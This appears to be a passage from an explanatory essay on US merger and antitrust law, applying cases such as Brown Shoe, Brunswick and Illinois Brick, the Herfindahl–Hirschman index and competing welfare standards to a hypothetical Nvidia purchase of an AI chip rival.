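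Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court ordered two Los Angeles grocery chains to separate, although together they had only 7.5% of local sales. The majority stressed Congress's fear that large companies were driving small ones out. In dissent, Justice Potter Stewart complained that the only consistency in such cases was that "the Government always wins".

The Supreme Court has not decided a major case about which mergers are illegal since the mid-1970s, so *Brown Shoe* (1962) is still a precedent, though lower courts now pay much more attention to economic effects. A judge who followed *Brown Shoe* closely might stop Nvidia from buying even a struggling startup whose chips might reach more customers under Nvidia.

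### Brunswick and losses from more competition

Brunswick made bowling equipment and sold much of it on credit. When the bowling boom ended in the 1960s, many customers couldn't pay, and Brunswick took over more than 200 bowling centers. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat and two other bowling businesses sued. They argued that without Brunswick, the failing centers near them would have closed and their own profits would have risen. A jury awarded them about $2.4 million, which the law tripled to about $7 million.

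In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim for damages by bowling centers whose competitors had stayed open because Brunswick bought them. Even if the purchases were illegal, the Court held, anyone suing for damages must prove an "antitrust injury", a loss that comes from whatever makes the conduct illegal. In 1986, the Court extended this requirement to companies that sue to stop a merger. The beef packer Monfort could not block a merger between two larger competitors by arguing that the merged company would cut prices.

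A cloud company could suffer both kinds of loss at once. If buying AMD let Nvidia charge Amazon more for GPUs, Amazon would lose because competition had weakened. If the purchase gave Nvidia a better chip and Amazon sold fewer Trainium chips as a result, Amazon's loss would resemble Pueblo's. The first two clouds' loss in the earlier example, where a third cloud entered the market, would also resemble Pueblo's.

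The antitrust-injury rule limits private lawsuits. The Justice Department and the FTC can sue without having been harmed themselves, and they can hear complaints from any company. But they should still ask whether the harm each company complains of comes from reduced competition.

### Illinois Brick and who can sue for damages

The State of Illinois and about 700 local governments accused makers of concrete blocks of fixing prices. The governments hadn't bought the blocks directly. Masonry contractors had, and they worked for the general contractors who put up the buildings. In *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled that indirect buyers generally can't sue for damages under federal antitrust law.

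The reason goes back to *Hanover Shoe*, a 1968 case in which the Court decided that a supplier can't escape damages by showing that its customer passed on the overcharge. If indirect buyers could also sue, the supplier might have to pay for the same overcharge twice. To avoid that, courts would have to work out how much of it each company in the chain had passed on. The Court preferred to give the whole claim to the first buyer, which can measure its overcharge most easily and has the most reason to sue.

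In Case 1 of the two-cloud example, the merger raised the price of a chip by 6 and the clouds then bought 36 chips, so the overcharge was 216. If the clouds sued and won, they would receive three times that, or 648, although their combined profit had fallen by only 152. Users also lost 152 but could recover nothing under federal law.

The Court accepted the risk that direct buyers might not sue for fear of upsetting their suppliers, but that risk is unusually large when the supplier also decides who gets scarce chips. Users who buy indirectly can still sue for damages under many states' laws, and they can generally ask a federal court to stop illegal conduct.

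The cloud companies could also be indirect buyers, because Nvidia often sells its chips to firms that assemble servers. Depending on the contracts, the assembler might have the federal claim for damages, even though the cloud company ultimately paid for the chips.

### When harm to a business is enough

*Illinois Brick* governs who can collect damages, not which mergers are legal. In merger cases, courts have accepted harm to business customers without proof that consumers paid more. Heinz and Beech-Nut, for example, sold baby food and competed for shelf space beside the market leader, Gerber, which they paid supermarkets to get. When they tried to merge, a trial judge refused to stop them, partly because the FTC hadn't shown that this rivalry lowered prices for shoppers. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2001, noting that no court had ever required such proof when a merger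 reduced competition for wholesale buyers.

In 2022 a federal judge blocked the publisher Penguin Random House from buying its competitor Simon & Schuster because writers of likely bestsellers would have received smaller advances. The government didn't have to show that books would become more expensive.

The government could therefore base a case against an Nvidia–AMD merger on what Microsoft pays for chips. It would still have to show that Microsoft would pay more, or get worse chips, because the two sellers had stopped competing. Testimony from customers may not be enough to show this, as it wasn't in the case against Oracle.

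### One merger under different standards

To compare the competing views of antitrust law, suppose a chip vendor with 80% of sales buys a rival with 5%. Cloud providers pay 30 per chip before the purchase and still pay 30 two years later. But the rival was working on a new design with a 20% chance of success. If it had succeeded, the price would have fallen to 24.

By the earlier arithmetic, a price of 24 would have raised consumer surplus from 800 to 968 and each cloud's profit from 400 to 484. On average, the purchase therefore costs users 33.6 in total and the two clouds together another 33.6, even though no price has gone up.

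Robert Bork, a law professor and later a federal judge, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that courts had been protecting inefficient companies at their customers' expense. He wanted judges to pursue consumer welfare alone, because a judge who has to help both small shops and their customers has no principled way to choose between them when their interests conflict. In 1979, the Supreme Court quoted Bork's account of the law's purpose. Brattle's *The Draft Merger Guidelines* (2023) argues that the Court has since used the consumer welfare standard in every antitrust case it has addressed, and that appeals courts have applied it to mergers.

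Bork's definition of consumer welfare was unusual because it included companies' profits as well as buyers' gains, which could change the result here. Suppose the merger saves the vendor 1 on each of the 40 chips it sells. Competition at a price of 24 would have raised the combined gains of users, clouds and the vendor by 162, so a 20% chance of it is worth 32.4. The certain saving of 40 is larger, so the merger would pass under Bork's definition, even though the vendor keeps the whole saving.

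Most later defenders count only the effect on buyers, including quality and innovation as well as price. On that view the merger is harmful, because buyers lose 67.2 on average and gain nothing. The 20% is hard to prove, though. A court can look up chip prices but can't observe the chip the rival would have made, so in practice flat prices may count for more than they should. Defenders of the standard can reply that if officials didn't need evidence of harm to buyers, they could block almost any merger by imagining a better future without it.

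**Limits on private power.** Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, made the best-known case against relying on prices in "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" (2017). Khan argued that a company can keep prices low while it takes control of services its competitors need, and that by the time prices rise, it may be too late to restore competition. People who share this view are often called neo-Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who distrusted large companies. They would point out that during a shortage, a dominant chip vendor can decide which companies grow, whatever it charges.

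A rule based on this view would bar a dominant company from buying a direct rival, so nobody would have to estimate the rival's chances. But it would also block purchases that rescue a failing product. It might discourage investors too, since some back chip startups in the hope of selling to Nvidia.

Large cloud companies also fit awkwardly into the neo-Brandeisian view, because they hold a lot of private power themselves. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division until February 2026, has warned that a dominant cloud provider could favor its own AI products through prices or access to computing. A neo-Brandeisian would have a better reason to protect the small rival for the sake of startups and smaller clouds than for the sake of Amazon or Microsoft.

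**The competitive process and trading partners.** The law professor Tim Wu proposed in 2018 that courts ask whether a company's conduct is part of competition or suppresses it, without trying to measure its effect on welfare. In the example, the vendor bought its rival instead of making a better chip, which fairly clearly suppresses competition. But every merger between competitors ends some competition, and a judge can't tell from Wu's question alone when the loss is large enough to matter.

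The economist Carl Shapiro has suggested a more specific test: conduct is harmful if it disrupts competition and thereby hurts the people or companies that trade with the firm. Under this test, the clouds' average loss of 33.6 would count as harm by itself. So would the lump-sum fee from the earlier example, which cost each cloud 76 but left users' prices unchanged in the short run. Pueblo's complaint wouldn't count, because Pueblo wasn't Brunswick's customer in the bowling market and lost money only because competition continued.

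Shapiro's test seems to suit AI chips best, because courts can see what clouds pay for chips much more easily than they can see how those payments affect an AI subscription. The test is less helpful when trading partners disagree. If the vendor gives one cloud an exclusive discount, as Intel did with Dell, that cloud gains while the others lose. A judge would then have to compare the result with what competition would have given all of them.

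### Protecting a rival because buyers need it

If the authorities block a dominant AI chip vendor from buying a rival, customers benefit because they keep an alternative. The rival's owners, who want to sell, lose the price they were about to receive. Critics often describe merger enforcement as protecting competitors, but that description doesn't fit this example.

Whether an antitrust authority should protect a chip company depends partly on how easily customers could replace it. Many companies are working on AI chips, so a startup with an ordinary design may be replaceable. AMD would be much harder to replace because it already has large customers, working software and access to manufacturing. An authority that protected the replaceable startup no matter the effect on customers would be protecting it for its own sake. It would also be protecting AMD for its own sake if it stopped Nvidia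 from cutting prices because AMD couldn't match them, unless the cuts were part of a plan to drive AMD out and raise prices later.

### Calculating the concentration change

American officials can begin with market shares rather than a forecast of future chips. The Justice Department (2023) and the FTC issued their current merger guidelines after a review that took nearly two years. In February 2025 the FTC's new chair, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the guidelines would stay in effect, partly because rewriting them takes so much time and money. In January 2026 an FTC lawyer said they were helping the agency assess AI deals (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*). No replacement is publicly known as of early December 2026.

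The Justice Department's *Guideline 1* uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of squared market shares. When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

If the two vendors have shares of 80% and 5%, their merger raises the index by 2 × 80 × 5 = 800 points. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30% of the market. The merged vendor's 85% share alone contributes 7,225 points, so this merger meets both tests by a wide margin.

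| Vendor's share | Rival's share | Increase in the index | Minimum index after the merger | Presumed illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 800 | 7,225 | Yes |
| 66% | 5% | 660 | 5,041 | Yes |
| 80% | 0.5% | 80 | 6,480 | No |
| 80% | No sales yet | 0 | 6,400 | No |

The second row uses a figure close to Nvidia's share of AI computing power when in-house chips are included. The presumption would still apply, so Nvidia couldn't avoid it just by persuading a court to include Google's TPUs in the market. If a vendor has 80% of the market, buying a rival with as little as 0.63% is enough to trigger the presumption. But buying a startup with a smaller share may not trigger it, even if the startup's next chip would have been the main threat to the vendor.

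The 2010 guidelines set higher thresholds, presuming harm only if the index ended above 2,500 and rose by more than 200. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* objects that the agencies have abandoned the consumer welfare standard for an outdated focus on market shares. The Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* makes a similar complaint about older theories of harm. But the 1,800-point and 100-point thresholds date from 1982, when the Reagan administration was moving antitrust policy toward Bork's ideas. An official can use market shares as a first sign of harm to buyers without giving up the consumer welfare standard.

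The 2023 merger guidelines shifted emphasis from market power to harm to "competition" more generally (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Fiona Scott Morton, who published a model of AI monopoly with Athey in 2025, praised the new guidelines for updating the economics of merger enforcement, according to The Regulatory Review's *Final Merger Guidelines Released* (2024). ITIF's *Merger Guidelines Memoranda Opening Blunder by Trump Administration* (2025) argues that the agencies should have replaced them. None of this affects the example much, because an 800-point increase would also exceed the 2010 thresholds.

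The guidelines don't bind courts. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) concluded that it was too early to tell how much they would change rulings, partly because the agencies hadn't yet tested the more aggressive theories in court. HeplerBroom's *Antitrust 2026* (June 2026) described judges as skeptical, to varying degrees, of some of the presumptions based on market structure. But the basic presumption against mergers that concentrate a market is much older than the guidelines. The Supreme Court adopted it in 1963, in a case about two Philadelphia banks, and said that a 30% share was clearly enough to threaten competition.

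### How the vendor could answer

The merging companies can rebut the presumption, for example by arguing that past sales exaggerate the rival's importance. In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers because one of them had already committed most of its reserves under long-term contracts and had little coal left to compete with. A chip vendor could make the same argument if its rival had no memory or factory capacity booked for the next two years. The argument could also work against the vendor, since a rival with 5% of current sales might have booked enough capacity for 15% of future sales.

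The vendor could also argue that the merger would make it more efficient. Under the guidelines, a saving counts only if the companies couldn't achieve it without the merger, can verify it and would pass on enough of it to prevent harm to competition. The saving also can't come from weakening competition, for example by forcing suppliers to accept less.

A seller with high margins would struggle to meet these conditions. Suppose the merger would raise the price of a chip by 6 if it saved no costs, and the merged company passes on half of any saving, as a monopolist with straight-line demand would. It would have to save 12 per chip to keep the price at 30. In the example a chip costs only 7.5 to produce, so even eliminating that cost wouldn't be enough. Sharing engineers could produce better chips, but the vendor would have to show that one team would improve them faster than two competing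 teams.

### When the rival has not yet grown

To challenge the purchase of a startup with few sales, officials would probably need a potential-competition argument. The simplest version is that the startup would otherwise have become a serious competitor. Another is that the startup already holds prices down because the vendor fears it will enter the market.

Judges have asked for strong evidence that a merger would eliminate a future competitor. In 2023 a federal judge refused to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app. The FTC had argued that Meta would otherwise have developed its own app. The judge accepted that this kind of argument could succeed, but required the FTC to show that Meta's chance of entering the market was noticeably greater than 50%.

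The rival in the example has only a 20% chance of success, so it would fail a test that requires probable success. But suppose the merger immediately lowered the chip price from 30 to 29. Consumer surplus would rise by about 27, which is less than the 33.6 that users lose on average when the rival's chance of success disappears. A judge who applies this test may therefore allow mergers that leave buyers worse off on average. But if judges blocked mergers over any small chance of success, a company could hardly ever buy a promising startup.

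Officials might do better under the law against maintaining a monopoly by excluding competitors. In the 2001 case against Microsoft, a federal appeals court refused to let monopolists crush "nascent, albeit unproven, competitors" at will. The government had to prove that Microsoft had a monopoly and had acted to exclude competitors, but not that the web browser Netscape would have defeated Windows. Buying a startup may be harder to challenge than the threats and restrictive contracts in that case.

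Waiting to see whether prices rise has risks too. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta because the FTC hadn't proved that Meta still had a monopoly, now that it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The ruling may well have been right about the market in 2025, but by then nobody could find out what an independent Instagram would have done.

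### Should officials discount self-interested objections?

Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm dismissed the objections to their deal as self-serving, and Nvidia could say the same if cloud companies opposed a purchase of AMD. That argument has some merit. A cloud company might object because it wants a better contract, sells its own chips or fears stronger competitors, so officials who simply counted complaints would be easy to manipulate.

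The usual reply is that a company's motive doesn't determine whether its evidence is true. If Microsoft produces an email in which Nvidia cuts its price to beat an offer from AMD, the email is equally good evidence whether Microsoft wants to protect its users or its profits. Nvidia has an interest too, so if officials ignored interested witnesses, they would have almost nobody left who understood the industry.

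Both sides are partly right, because a company's motive matters more when judging its opinions than when judging its documents. Suppose an official thinks a merger is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If a cloud provider that only buys chips would object to 60% of harmful mergers and 20% of harmless ones, its objection should raise the official's estimated probability of harm from 50% to 75%. A provider that also sells chips might object to 40% of each kind, because it dislikes any merger that gives it a stronger competitor. Its objection should leave the estimate at 50%.

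An objection is more convincing when it goes against the company's interest. In Case 3, the cloud that made all its own chips gained 84 from the merger. If such a company warned that chip prices would rise, officials would have good reason to listen. They should first check whether it had another motive, such as fear of losing manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

A cloud company can also mislead officials with genuine documents by handing over only those that help its case. Officials could make this harder by legally requiring its records on every large chip order and comparing them with Nvidia's records of the same negotiations.

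Officials should also judge the harm a cloud provider describes separately from the remedy it wants. Microsoft might correctly predict higher prices and then ask for a guaranteed discount for itself. Officials could accept the prediction and still insist on a remedy that protects every buyer.

### Secure supply and political power

Some consequences of a merger don't show up in prices. A country might want several chip designers so that a design flaw, a cyberattack or a dispute with one company doesn't halt its AI industry. Keeping AMD independent would help with those risks, but not with a disruption at TSMC, which makes chips for both AMD and Nvidia. An authority that wanted secure supply would also have to consider where chips are made, which merger law can do little about.

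Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that European officials plan to finalize new merger guidelines by the end of 2026 and explain how improving environmental "resilience" could help a deal win approval. Companies may try to make similar arguments about secure supply. More secure supply could be a real benefit, but it would be at least as hard to measure as lost innovation, and people could use it to defend a merger as easily as to oppose one.

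Political power is a reason for caution about large mergers, since a bigger company can spend more on lobbying and governments may come to depend on it. But if antitrust officials had to judge political power directly, they might go easier on companies that supported the government. They are already closer to politics than they used to be. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a recent Supreme Court decision left the FTC as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is. In September 2026, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward defended political appointees' role in antitrust cases, arguing that the Constitution doesn't let the department's leaders simply defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*.

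Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* describes two disputes over lobbying on mergers. Twelve states and the District of Columbia are challenging a settlement that let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy Juniper Networks, after a former senior official alleged that lobbyists had improperly influenced it. The Justice Department also let the large real estate brokerages Compass and Anywhere merge without an in-depth review. The Wall Street Journal reported that Compass had appealed to officials above Slater, who wanted to investigate further.

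These allegations don't prove that lobbying changed either result, but they suggest a practical advantage of starting with market shares. Lobbyists can argue at length about innovation, secure supply or national interest. They have much less room to dispute whether a merger between firms with 80% and 5% of the market raises the concentration index by more than the 100-point threshold, since the increase is 2 × 80 × 5, or 800 points.
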